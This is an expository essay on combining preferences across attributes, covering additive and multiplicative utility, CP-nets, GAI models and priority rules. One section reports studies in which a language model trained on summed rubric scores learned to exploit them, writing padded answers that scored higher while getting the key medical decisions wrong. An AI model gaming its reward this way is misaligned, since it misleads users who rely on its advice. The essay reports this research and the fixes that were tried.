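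Asking the additive-independence question would have prevented this. To Carla, a coin toss between having both free time and company and having neither is worth 0.5, while a coin toss between free time alone and company alone is worth 0.4. K is positive when attributes reinforce each other, as they do for her, and negative when they can substitute for each other.

The philosopher G. E. Moore described the same pattern in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that bare consciousness and a beautiful object that nobody sees each have little or no value, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. He also suggested that a crime together with its punishment may be less bad than the crime alone, although the punishment is a second evil.

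Moore distinguished the value something has "as a whole", which comes from the combination, from its value "on the whole", which includes the parts. Multiplying out Carla's utility function gives u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂. In Moore's terms, having both free time and company has a value of 0.2 as a whole and 1 on the whole. He thought a part has the same intrinsic value wherever it occurs. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, think a part's value can change with its surroundings. They could say that free time is worth 0.4 to Carla when she is alone and 0.6 when she has company. Both descriptions fit the same utility function, so the dispute cannot be settled from her preferences.

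### What interviews and experiments have found

Analysts sometimes deal with a failed test by redefining the attributes. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes interviews at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms, where he worked first with Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firms. Preferential independence seemed reasonable for most pairs of attributes, but it failed when they split pay rises into separate attributes for three ranks of staff. How much profit they would give up to raise the most junior group's pay depended on how large a rise the senior groups were getting, because they cared about fairness between ranks. They went back to a single attribute for pay and relied on the managers to keep fairness in mind.

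The final list had ten attributes. To find the constant k for retained earnings, Keeney asked Nair to compare having retained earnings at their best level and the other nine attributes at their worst with a gamble between having all ten at their best and all ten at their worst. Nair was indifferent when the chance of the best outcome was 67%, so k was 0.67. The ten constants added up to 4.505, so the attributes could not be combined as a weighted sum, which requires constants that add up to 1. Scaling them down to meet that requirement would have cut the value of high retained earnings alone from 0.67 to 0.15.

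The managers explained that a company with plenty of retained earnings could take care of its other needs later. The answer also depended on how long those needs would have to wait. When the levels described a single year instead of a three-year average, Nair's figure was 75%.

Health researchers also use the multiplicative form. Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, fitted one to interviews with 774 people in Japan about eight aspects of health. They measured losses on a scale from 0 for perfect health to 1 for the worst level on all eight aspects. The worst level of vision alone is a loss of 0.58, and the worst level of pain alone is a loss of 0.53. Adding these gives 1.11, which is more than the loss for the worst possible state. The fitted function gives 0.80 for the two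 together. Relieving the pain therefore reduces the loss by 0.53 for someone with no other problem, but by only 0.22 for someone who also has the worst level of vision.

Here, an improvement in one aspect of health is worth more when the others are good, which is the opposite of the pattern at Woodward-Clyde. Noto and colleagues compared their function's predictions for 53 health states with valuations from a separate group of 263 people. Agreement was 0.742, where 1 would be perfect. Health and money seem to combine in a similar way. According to *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, studies tend to reject a sum of the two in favour of a product, because extra wealth is worth more to people with better health and longer lives.

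von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, tested additive independence with gambles for gasoline and ground beef. Participants tended to prefer a gamble with balanced outcomes, such as a coin toss between gasoline and beef, to a coin toss between both and neither. The chance of getting each good was the same, so under additive independence they would have been indifferent. The effect was strong and did not depend on the instructions or on how participants gave their answers. It also seemed unrelated to whether they treated the two goods as complements, so it may reflect caution about ending up with nothing.

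However, the interview method can produce violations. Participants first adjusted one gamble until it seemed as good as a standard. In later choices, they tended to prefer the adjusted gamble, which violates every independence condition and fits no standard model. Von Winterfeldt therefore recommends checking statements of indifference against actual choices.

Sums nevertheless predict people's judgements of sure outcomes well. In the experiments that von Winterfeldt reviews, the correlation between a weighted sum and people's overall ratings was usually in the 0.80s and often in the 0.90s. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had argued that a sum will approximate almost any rule if more of each attribute is always better and judgements are noisy, so people need not be adding to produce such correlations. Suppose two attributes each range from 1 to 5 and a person multiplies them. Across all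 25 combinations, her scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the plain sum. Yet she prefers an option with levels 2 and 3 to one with levels 5 and 1, which has the higher sum. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that value is additive, and an adviser who relies on the sum because of it can still recommend the wrong option.

### Splits that hold only locally

The theorems above assume that any level of one attribute can occur with any level of the others. Stuart Armstrong gives an example where this is true only locally. He first described a preference by dividing each possible world into a foreground, which we compare, and a background, which stays the same. This works for preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, because we can swap one for the other without changing the rest of the world.

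"One more person is better" is harder to represent. It makes sense in an idyllic village, on a crowded Earth and in a star-spanning civilisation. But a village might have a few thousand people and the civilisation 10²⁰, and a village of 10²⁰ people is impossible. Population size and kind of world therefore can't vary independently. An interviewer can't ask whether someone would rank very large populations the same way in a village, and a sum can't summarise the value of every combination because some combinations don't exist.

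Armstrong instead links each world to the same world with one person fewer and records that the more populous one is better. Within one kind of world, this works just like a separate score for population, but it does not compare a village of 1,000 with a civilisation of 10²⁰. Mathematicians have proved additive theorems for sets in which some combinations are missing, but these need further conditions on the remaining combinations.

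The same difficulty arose at Woodward-Clyde. Keeney and Nair first planned to consider average staff education levels from one to three degrees per professional. They realised that near either extreme the company could not exist in anything like its present form, so they narrowed the range to between 1.5 and 2.5. Nair accepted the independence conditions only for the ranges on the final list.

### Grading language models by checklist

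Developers now train language models on summed scores when no program can check whether an answer is right. A second model grades each answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and the model being trained learns to earn a high total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging the scores as the default. It also shows that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. With equal weights, a criterion that raises the grader's score by 0.8 when met counts four times as much as one that raises it by 0.2.

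Summing scores on individual criteria can reward bad medical answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on summed medical rubrics. The model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

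The researchers traced much of the problem to the sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then put the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all of its criteria. This recovered a third of the loss, whereas making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. Such a group is an extreme case of Carla's preferences, because each part is worth nothing without the rest. If a model meets each of two criteria half the time, independently, meeting a third criterion in the same group earns on average only a quarter of the group's weight. The full method also penalises faults that the original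 criteria left out. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Outside medicine, the results were mixed. Two other language models compared answers without seeing any rubric. Both usually preferred the model trained on sums when the task was dialogue, and almost always when it was writing, perhaps because fewer criteria are indispensable there. They disagreed on science tasks.

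*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that how researchers combine the scores matters little. With the criteria and the verdicts on them held fixed, neither changing the weights nor arranging the criteria in a hierarchy consistently improved the results. But that experiment used rubrics to evaluate answers, whereas the medical experiment trained a model to maximise the total. The two findings are compatible because a sum can rank ordinary answers well, as the high correlations in the older experiments suggest, and still fail when training leads a model to answers that exploit it.

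Other researchers keep the sum but restrict when it applies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it is a weighted sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead adjusts each criterion's score using a graph of how the criteria depend on each other.

Some models do not use fixed weights. *PrefPalette* (2025) combines attribute scores with weights that depend on the context. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model with one output for each attribute and a separate output for overall preference, so the overall score does not have to be a sum of the others. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) finds that the best weights differ between types of task. For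 example, the weights for scientific rigour and for chat have a correlation of −0.46.

Asking people for their weights may not help much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had stated how much seven attributes of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised an attribute tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of it computed from the text. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those computed measures. Information about the individual improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of everyone together. People differed consistently in how much weight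 they gave to length and some other features, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate one person's weights accurately.

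## Writing down preferences that depend on circumstances

Suppose Nora prefers white wine to red with fish soup, but red to white with vegetable soup. No sum of separate scores for soup and wine can represent her preferences, because white wine would have to score both higher and lower than red. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can represent them. Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets for people who lack the patience for a long interview and can give little more than simple rankings.

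### Rankings with conditions attached

To build a CP-net, an interviewer takes one attribute at a time and asks which other attributes could change the person's ranking of its levels. Nora says that her ranking of the wines depends on the soup, so soup is a parent of wine. She then ranks the wines once for each soup. Nothing affects her ranking of the soups, so she gives that only once. Her network is an arrow from soup to wine, with three rankings attached:

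- Fish soup ≻ vegetable soup.
- With fish soup, white wine ≻ red wine.
- With vegetable soup, red wine ≻ white wine.

Each ranking is a ceteris paribus preference, which means it holds when everything else is equal. Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

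The formal condition behind the network is conditional preferential independence. Under this condition, one group of attributes, x, is preferentially independent of another, y, once a third group is fixed. For every setting z of the third group,

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

In a CP-net, every attribute must be independent, in this sense, of all the others, given its parents. If Nora's meal came with a dessert, her ranking of the wines could depend on the soup but not on the dessert.

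This keeps the record short. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 options, but if the first attribute has no parent and each of the others has one, 19 rankings are enough. Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rankings for that attribute, and a parent with many levels increases it more. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, give the example of a trader at online auctions who prefers to pay by check up to $50 and by credit card above that. With prices from $1 to $1,000, the table for payment would need 1,000 rows. They replace these with two rows, one for prices up to $50 and one for prices above it, and the network still ranks every individual price.

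A CP-net records whatever dependences a person reports. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes a test of which dependences she should have, given her beliefs about what causes what. Under the paper's condition, an attribute's value is independent of other things once its direct effects are fixed. In the usual directed networks, this independence comes from fixing the attribute's parents instead.

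### From three rankings to an order of meals

Nora's rankings directly compare only meals that differ in one attribute, but transitivity links these comparisons into a chain. Her second ranking puts fish soup with white wine above fish soup with red. Her first, applied to meals with red wine, puts fish soup with red above vegetable soup with red. Her third puts vegetable soup with red above vegetable soup with white. Together they order all four meals:

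| Place | Meal | Preference it breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fish soup, white wine | None |
| 2 | Fish soup, red wine | Wine |
| 3 | Vegetable soup, red wine | Soup |
| 4 | Vegetable soup, white wine | Soup and wine |

The second and third meals each violate one preference, and the network ranks violating the soup preference as worse, even though Nora never said that soup matters more than wine. This ranking follows because "fish soup is better, all else equal" also applies to meals with red wine, which she may not have had in mind.

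Suppose fish soup is worth s to her and a wine that suits the soup is worth m. From top to bottom, the meals in the table are worth s + m, s, m and 0, so the order is right only if s is larger than m. If s is 2 and m is 3, she would rather have vegetable soup with red wine than fish soup with red wine, so her first ranking is false for meals with red wine. She might still agree with it if someone asked only which soup she prefers, because her favourite meal includes fish soup. An interviewer can catch the mistake by asking about the soups twice, once with each wine.

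The same requirement appears in UCP-nets, an extension of CP-nets that attaches utilities to their rankings. Roughly, the smallest gain from improving an attribute must exceed the sum of the largest possible gains from all its children. McGeachie (2007) describes this requirement in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* and points out that a person who fills in the numbers cannot easily see whether the numbers satisfy it.

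Indifference can cause an outright contradiction. Suppose Nora's friend Omar does not mind which soup he has, as long as the wine suits it. If the interviewer records this as indifference between the soups, all else equal, Omar's preferences become

fish with white ≻ fish with red ∼ vegetable with red ≻ vegetable with white ∼ fish with white.

As written, Omar's preferences now rank fish soup with white wine above itself. But he meant that he is indifferent between the two well-matched meals, which differ in both soup and wine. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating soup and wine as a single attribute in such cases, or letting each depend on the other.

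### What happens when a dependence is missing

An assistant that has watched Nora order fish soup and white wine every week might record separate preferences for fish soup and for white wine. This record gives the same favourite meal as the network, so the assistant orders well while the restaurant has fish soup. When the fish soup runs out, the assistant orders vegetable soup with white wine, her least favourite of the four meals. Watching her longer would not have helped, because she never had to choose a wine for vegetable soup.

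Adding the exception later is not always possible either. In McGeachie's example, an investor generally prefers stocks to bonds but prefers bonds in a recession. As ceteris paribus preferences, these contradict each other, because the general one also applies when both outcomes being compared include a recession. A CP-net can represent both preferences if it makes the state of the economy a parent of the investment and ranks stocks and bonds separately for each state. The investor therefore has to think of recessions when building the network, or rebuild part of it later.

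### When two choices depend on each other

A network is acyclic if no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net without ties is consistent, meaning that at least one complete ranking of the options agrees with all its tables. They construct such a ranking by first ordering the options by an attribute that has no parents. They then order the options that share a level of that attribute in the same way, using the remaining attributes.

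Some ordinary preferences can only be represented by a CP-net with a cycle. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who wants red wine if the meal is meat and meat if the wine is red, and likewise pairs white wine with fish. Each preference depends on the other choice, so each variable is a parent of the other in the network. The network is consistent and ranks both well-matched meals above both mismatched ones, but it does not rank the two well-matched meals against each other. No acyclic CP-net produces this ranking. If a suitable wine matters more to Nora than fish soup, she also needs a network of this type, and it won't capture her preference for the fish soup meal over the vegetable one.

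Other cycles are inconsistent. Suppose someone wants a scarf that matches her coat and a coat that differs from her scarf, and each comes in black or white. If both are black, she would prefer a white coat. She would then prefer a white scarf to match it, then a black coat to differ from the scarf, and then a black scarf to match the coat, which returns her to where she started. Each of her rankings is sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle, as Mr. S.'s preferences among professorships did.

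### Finding the best option and comparing two options

In an acyclic network without ties, an algorithm can find the best option by visiting each attribute once, parents before children. It gives attributes without parents their best level, and every other attribute the best level given its parents' levels. It leaves unchanged any attribute that circumstances have already fixed. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

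Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. In their example, a physician's CP-net covers six items from two years of tests. By default, the system hides the latest CT scan and the notes and shows a processed version of the latest X-ray. If a reader zooms in on part of the CT scan, the system shows the plain X-ray and adds a summary of the notes. If the reader then hides that X-ray, the system also hides the X-ray from the year before and shows the older notes. The physician did not have to plan for each combination of choices.

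Checking whether the network ranks one option above another can be much harder. In an acyclic network, it does so exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the worse option to the better one. A flip changes one attribute to a level that its table ranks higher, given the current levels of its parents. Some flips lead to dead ends. Suppose a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers, and wants a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they don't. The network ranks a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt above a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because changing the jacket and then the shirt turns the second outfit into the first. But a search that began by changing the trousers to black could not reach the first outfit, because no improving flip turns them white again.

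The difficulty depends on the shape of the network. These results are for attributes with two levels:

| Network | Comparing two given options |
|---|---|
| Tree, where each attribute has at most one parent | Time grows with the square of the number of attributes |
| No loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time, if the number of parents is limited |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
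| Any acyclic network | NP-hard |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving one. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if its own solutions are also quick to check. Boutilier and colleagues could not establish whether comparison in all acyclic networks is NP-complete, partly because the shortest series of flips can be exponentially long if attributes may have any number of parents. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that comparison in networks with cycles is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Testing whether a network with cycles is consistent is also PSPACE-complete.

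These results describe the worst cases, and many uses of a CP-net don't require working out whether one option beats another. For example, a shop may only need to list its products so that none appears above one that the customer's network ranks higher. If the network is acyclic and has n attributes, the shop can order m products this way in time proportional to n × m².

### Scores for overlapping groups of attributes

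Even an acyclic CP-net can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose Nora's meal also has a main course, and she prefers meat to fish. She does not want fish twice, so she prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish. Her wine preference still depends only on the soup. These five rankings determine her preference in 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight possible meals. The unranked pair is meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first meal violates her soup and wine preferences, while the second violates only her preference for meat. The network does not determine whether violating both the soup and wine preferences is worse than violating the main-course preference.

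Numbers can settle the matter. Generalised additive models, or GAI models, add up scores for groups of attributes, and an attribute may belong to several groups. For Nora's meals, the utility function could be

u(main, soup, wine) = u₁(main, soup) + u₂(soup, wine).

Let u₁ be 10 for meat with fish soup, 6 for meat with vegetable soup, 4 for fish with vegetable soup and 0 for fish with fish soup. Let u₂ be 1 if the wine suits the soup and 0 otherwise. The meat dinner in the unranked pair then scores 6 and the fish dinner 5. If a suitable wine is worth 3 instead, the meat dinner still scores 6 but the fish dinner scores 7. Both versions agree with every ranking in the network.

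Peter Fishburn proved in 1967 that such a model exists exactly when the groups are additively independent. For Nora, this means her preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each main course and soup pairing and each soup and wine pairing. A plain sum is the special case with one attribute per group. Ben's score for jobs, with its product of spare money and free hours, is a GAI model with two groups that do not overlap. A model of ten yes-or-no attributes linked in a chain of nine overlapping pairs needs 36 numbers to cover 1,024 options.

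Overlap makes the scores harder to interpret. If we subtract 6 from both entries for fish soup in u₁ and add 6 to both entries for fish soup in u₂, every meal keeps the same total. But u₁ now scores meat with fish soup at 4 and meat with vegetable soup at 6, as if Nora preferred the vegetable soup. An interviewer therefore cannot ask her for the entries of u₁ directly.

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) solves this by fixing the attributes that share a group with the ones in question. Suppose the interviewer specifies red wine. With the first set of scores, meat with vegetable soup is then worth 7, on a scale from 0 for fish with fish soup to 10 for meat with fish soup. Nora would be indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best combination and a 30% chance of the worst. With white wine, the chance of the best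 combination would be 50%, so the question has no single answer until the interviewer specifies the wine. The interviewer need not mention a dessert that shares no group with the main course or the soup, because it would not affect the answer.

These questions put the combinations within one group on a common scale. To relate the groups to each other, the interviewer also needs the utilities of two complete options per group. One option has the group's best combination and the other has its worst, with all other attributes at standard levels in both. Questions about complete options are harder to answer because people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once.

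Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a model of car rental with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. With 13 groups of at most five attributes each, they could describe a customer's preferences with 378 numbers, which is still far too many to ask for. They therefore asked yes-or-no questions instead of requesting exact figures, such as whether the customer prefers one combination of attributes to a particular gamble. A program chose the questions whose answers were likely to improve its recommendation most. After 50 questions, the loss from recommending the wrong car had fallen by at least half. Random questions reduced it by at most 20%, even after 100. The program was given the 26 utilities that relate the groups, so a real customer would have to answer more questions.

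Their other method, from *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), considers every utility function that fits the answers so far, without guessing how likely each one is. It recommends the car whose largest possible shortfall from the best car is smallest. In the same rental problem, that shortfall fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when the program asked only about single groups of attributes. Eliminating it required questions about complete cars. The customers in both experiments were simulated and never tired or contradicted themselves, and the program knew from the start which attributes belonged together. Finding the groups for a real person would take more questions, so these counts are best read as lower limits.

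### Trade-off statements as slopes

People also volunteer remarks such as "colour is five times as important as price", perhaps when repainting a house. McGeachie reads this as a constraint on the slopes of the utility function. Utility must rise at least five times as fast with better colour as with a better price:

∂u/∂(colour) ≥ 5 × ∂u/∂(price).

Economists call the ratio of the two slopes the marginal rate of substitution. For statements about several attributes at once, he compares slopes in directions that combine them. For an attribute that changes in steps, he replaces the slope with the difference in utility between two levels.

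The remark has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units. If shades of paint are scored out of ten, it means one point of colour is worth at least $500 when price is measured in hundreds of dollars saved, but at least $5 when price is measured in single dollars saved.

A ratio may also hold in some circumstances but not in others. By Ben's score for jobs, an extra free hour is worth two and a half times as much as an extra $1,000 at the bank, but only two thirds as much at the clinic. So the statement "an hour is worth at least twice as much as $1,000" is true for Ben at the bank but false at the clinic. McGeachie lets people attach conditions to such statements.

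He does not address how to interview people, but his method does not require a set number of answers. In his example, a man shopping for a laptop tells a program that he prefers a $1,500 machine to a slightly faster one at $2,000, and later that weight is more important than price. The program turns each remark into a constraint and, if the constraints do not conflict, builds a GAI model that satisfies them all. It treats attributes as independent unless a remark suggests otherwise, so it could repeat the assistant's mistake with Nora's wine.

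When a person has said little about their preferences, many utility functions may fit what they said. Suppose Ana has said only that a free hour is worth at least $2,000 a year to her, and she is comparing the bank and the clinic on pay and free time alone. The bank is better if a free hour is worth $2,000 a year to her, and the clinic is better if it is worth $4,000. A program that picked either figure would give her a recommendation that her remark does not support. The two jobs tie at $3,000, so asking whether a free hour is worth more than that to her would settle the choice.

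## Combining criteria by priority or by weight

Asking Ana what a free hour is worth to her assumes that she would trade free time for pay at some rate, but she may not have one. Each of her criteria ranks the four jobs, and several rules can combine those rankings without an exchange rate.

| Criterion | Ranking of the jobs |
|---|---|
| Pay | Bank ≻ clinic ≻ council ≻ school |
| Free time | School ≻ clinic ∼ council ≻ bank |
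| Usefulness | Clinic ∼ school ≻ bank ∼ council |

If every criterion is complete and transitive, as these are, the four main rules have the following properties.

| Rule | Result always transitive? | Result always complete? | What it needs besides the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Union | No | Yes, but often in both directions | Nothing |
| Strict priority | Yes | Yes | An order of importance |
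| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | A common unit |

### Agreement and union

The rule of agreement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, ranks one option at least as high as another only if every criterion does. It produced Ana's cautious ranking, which left five of the six pairs undecided. The result is transitive because each criterion is. But the rule settles few pairs, and fewer with every criterion she adds. If each criterion ordered a pair by a coin toss, three criteria would agree a quarter of the time, and ten would agree about once in 500 times.

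At the other extreme, union ranks A above B if any criterion does. The bank ranks higher on pay and the school on free time, so union ranks each above the other.

The rule is more useful for criteria that cover different pairs. Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* describes someone who prefers newer cars within each make and is searching a list of three: a 2002 Volkswagen, a 1997 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia. The search returns the 2002 Volkswagen and the Kia, because she has not compared makes. She then adds that she prefers a Volkswagen to any other make of the same year. The union of the two preferences puts the newer Volkswagen above the older one and the older one above the Kia, but doesn't directly compare the newer one with the Kia. The software has to add that link, and the Kia then drops out.

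Chomicki points out that union ignores conflicts, so someone has to rule them out beforehand. Checking each pair for disagreement is not enough. Suppose one ranking contains only A ≻ B and C ≻ D, and another only B ≻ C and D ≻ A. Each is consistent, and they never order the same pair in opposite ways. Yet their union is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. (With three options, such a cycle always involves a direct disagreement. Two of its three links must come from the same ranking, which by transitivity contradicts the third.)

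### Strict priority

A lexicographic rule orders the criteria by priority and ranks any two options by the first criterion on which they differ. If usefulness comes first and pay second, Ana's ranking is clinic, school, bank, council. If free time comes first and pay second, her ranking is school, clinic, council, bank.

Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that the resulting preference is complete and transitive whenever the criteria are. It is complete because either some criterion separates two options or they tie on all of them. For transitivity, suppose A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. All three options tie on every criterion before the first one that separates A from B or B from C. On that criterion, A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, with at least one preference strict, so A beats C.

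A few criteria in order of priority can produce a long ranking. Three yes-or-no criteria are enough to rank eight levels of quality, which involves 28 comparisons between levels, and n levels need log₂ n such criteria, rounded up. Ordered criteria can also represent rankings that no single utility function can. For example, ranking by usefulness and then pay, when both vary continuously, takes two utility functions in order. The economist John Chipman showed in 1960 that an ordered list of utility functions can represent any complete and transitive ranking.

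If each criterion has finitely many levels, a single utility function can represent strict priority, and that function can be a weighted sum. If usefulness comes in whole points and salaries range from $50,000 to $90,000, the score 41 × usefulness + pay in thousands always ranks the more useful job first, because one point adds 41 and pay can differ by at most 40. With half points, the same score can rank a less useful job first, since half a point adds 20.5 and an extra $30,000 adds 30.

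Strict priority is also easy to compute with. Wilson and George's *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) shows that, for many kinds of preference statement, a program can check whether some order of priority fits the statements by adding one criterion at a time, without revising earlier choices. Suppose Ana says only that she prefers the clinic to the bank and the bank to the council. Pay can't come first, because the bank pays more than the clinic. Free time can't come first either, because the council job leaves more of it than the bank job. Usefulness can come first, with pay second to break the tie between the bank and the council in the bank's favor. However, Ana's finished ranking ties the clinic with the school but not the bank with the council, and no order of these three criteria produces that.

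### When trifles decide

The drawback is that the smallest gain on the first criterion outweighs any loss on the others. If usefulness comes first, Ana must prefer a job rated 8.01 over the clinic job, rated 8, even if the higher-rated job pays $20,000 and leaves her no free time. The more finely she measures usefulness, the fewer jobs tie on it, and the less often pay and free time affect her choice.

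Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose she puts safety first and compares jobs by the risk of a fatal accident. Almost any two jobs differ slightly in that risk, if only because of the commute, so her other criteria would almost never affect her choice.

A natural remedy is to ignore small differences, but this can make preferences intransitive. *Lexicographic decomposition of preferences* explains intransitive preferences as shifts from one criterion to another, and Mr. S.'s circular preferences among professorships fit that explanation. He would have those preferences if he looked at salary first, treated differences below $1,000 as ties, and broke ties by academic rank. Mandler's proof does not cover this rule, because "within $1,000" is not a transitive relation.

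Fixed thresholds avoid the cycle. Ben needs $70,000 a year to support his parents, so his leading criterion could be whether a job pays at least that much. Many jobs tie on this criterion, and his other criteria decide among them. But at the threshold, a one-dollar difference in salary still outweighs all his other criteria. That may be right for a debt with a fixed monthly payment, but most needs have no exact cutoff, so the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

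### Conditions that only priority meets

Despite these drawbacks, there is an argument that priority is the only acceptable rule. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002), in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, prove that the lexicographic rule, in a general form that allows criteria of equal rank, is the only way of combining preference relations that meets certain natural conditions. Their conditions are similar to those that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining the rankings of voters. Applied to criteria, Arrow's main conditions are:

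- Generality: the rule works whatever rankings the criteria give.
- Transitivity: the combined ranking is transitive.
- Unanimity: if A is better than B on every criterion, the combined ranking puts A above B.
- Independence: the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B.

Arrow also required that no single voter always prevail, and proved that no method of producing a complete ranking can meet all the conditions together. Strict priority violates the requirement about a single voter, because the leading criterion always prevails. The violation matters much less when the criteria belong to one person, because it is not unfair to the other criteria.

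An example with two criteria shows why these conditions lead to priority. Suppose A is more useful than B, B pays more than A, and the combined ranking puts A above B. By independence, it must put A above B whenever A is more useful and B pays more, regardless of where the other options rank. Now suppose the order by usefulness is A, B, C and the order by pay is B, C, A. The combined ranking again puts A above B, and it puts B above C because B is better on both criteria. By transitivity, A is above C. But A is more useful than C, and C pays more than A, so usefulness decides this pair too. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that usefulness must decide every conflict.

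The rule also cannot treat conflicts as ties. If A and B tied in the second case, A would still rank above C, so usefulness would have to decide every conflict, including the one between A and B. The only remaining possibility is to leave all such conflicts unranked, which is the rule of agreement. To ensure that pay decides between equally useful jobs, the conditions also need a slightly stronger form of unanimity, in which A ranks above B if it is better on some criterion and worse on none.

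With more criteria, some may have priority over others while the rest have equal rank. Andréka and colleagues prove that two operators, which they call "but" and "on the other hand", suffice to express any such arrangement of finitely many criteria. Girard (2008), in *Modal logic for belief and preference change*, writes them with the symbols ∥ and /:

- x ∥ y ranks A at least as high as B if both x and y do.
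- x / y ranks A at least as high as B if both x and y do, or if x ranks A strictly higher.

If Ana puts usefulness first and gives pay and free time equal rank, her rule is usefulness / (pay ∥ free time). It ranks the clinic and the school above the bank and the council, but doesn't rank the clinic against the school or the bank against the council. Seven equations are enough to derive every other equation that holds for these operators. One of them is x / (y ∥ z) = (x / y) ∥ (x / z), so Ana could get the same result by ranking the jobs by usefulness and then pay, ranking them again by usefulness and then free time, and keeping what the two rankings agree on.

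If x leaves a pair unranked, so does x / y. Chomicki's definition of priority instead lets the second criterion decide such pairs, which can create a cycle. Suppose the leading criterion ranks only A above B, and the other ranks B first, C second and A last. The combined ranking is then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. So a person who has not compared two options on her most important criterion shouldn't treat them as tied on it.

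For the operator /, only the order of the criteria matters, so (x / y) / z is the same as x / (y / z). *Lexicographic Logic* (Charalambidis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2020) instead grades how well an option satisfies a set of wishes, and these grades also depend on how the wishes are grouped. For example, a buyer might want a car to be electric, fast and blue, in that order, and find one that is electric but neither fast nor blue. The car fully satisfies the main wish if that wish is "electric", but satisfies it only in part, and gets a lower grade, if it is "electric, then fast". Both groupings still rank the eight possible kinds of car in the same order.

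*Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* (van Benthem and Grossi, 2011) proves that agreement on a different set of properties can reproduce any ranking based on priorities among properties. Suppose Ana wants a job that is useful and, as a lower priority, well paid. Priority puts jobs with both properties first, then those that are only useful, then those that are only well paid, then the rest. Agreement gives the same ranking if she uses three properties instead: "useful and well paid", "useful", and "useful or well paid". This conversion quickly becomes impractical, since ten properties in strict order of priority would become 1,023.

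### What weights require

A defender of weights rejects the independence condition, which considers only which option is better on each criterion. A weighted sum also depends on how much better it is. Ana's score, pay + 2 × free hours + 3 × usefulness, puts the clinic above the bank by 144 to 139. If the clinic cut its salary from $60,000 to $54,000, each criterion would still rank the two jobs in the same order, but the bank would score higher, by 139 to 138.

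The defender has a good case, because ignoring the size of differences lets a hundredth of a point of usefulness outweigh $40,000. Maskin (2022), in *Arrow’s Theorem, May’s Axioms, and Borda’s Rule*, makes a similar complaint about voting, where independence makes the result insensitive to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

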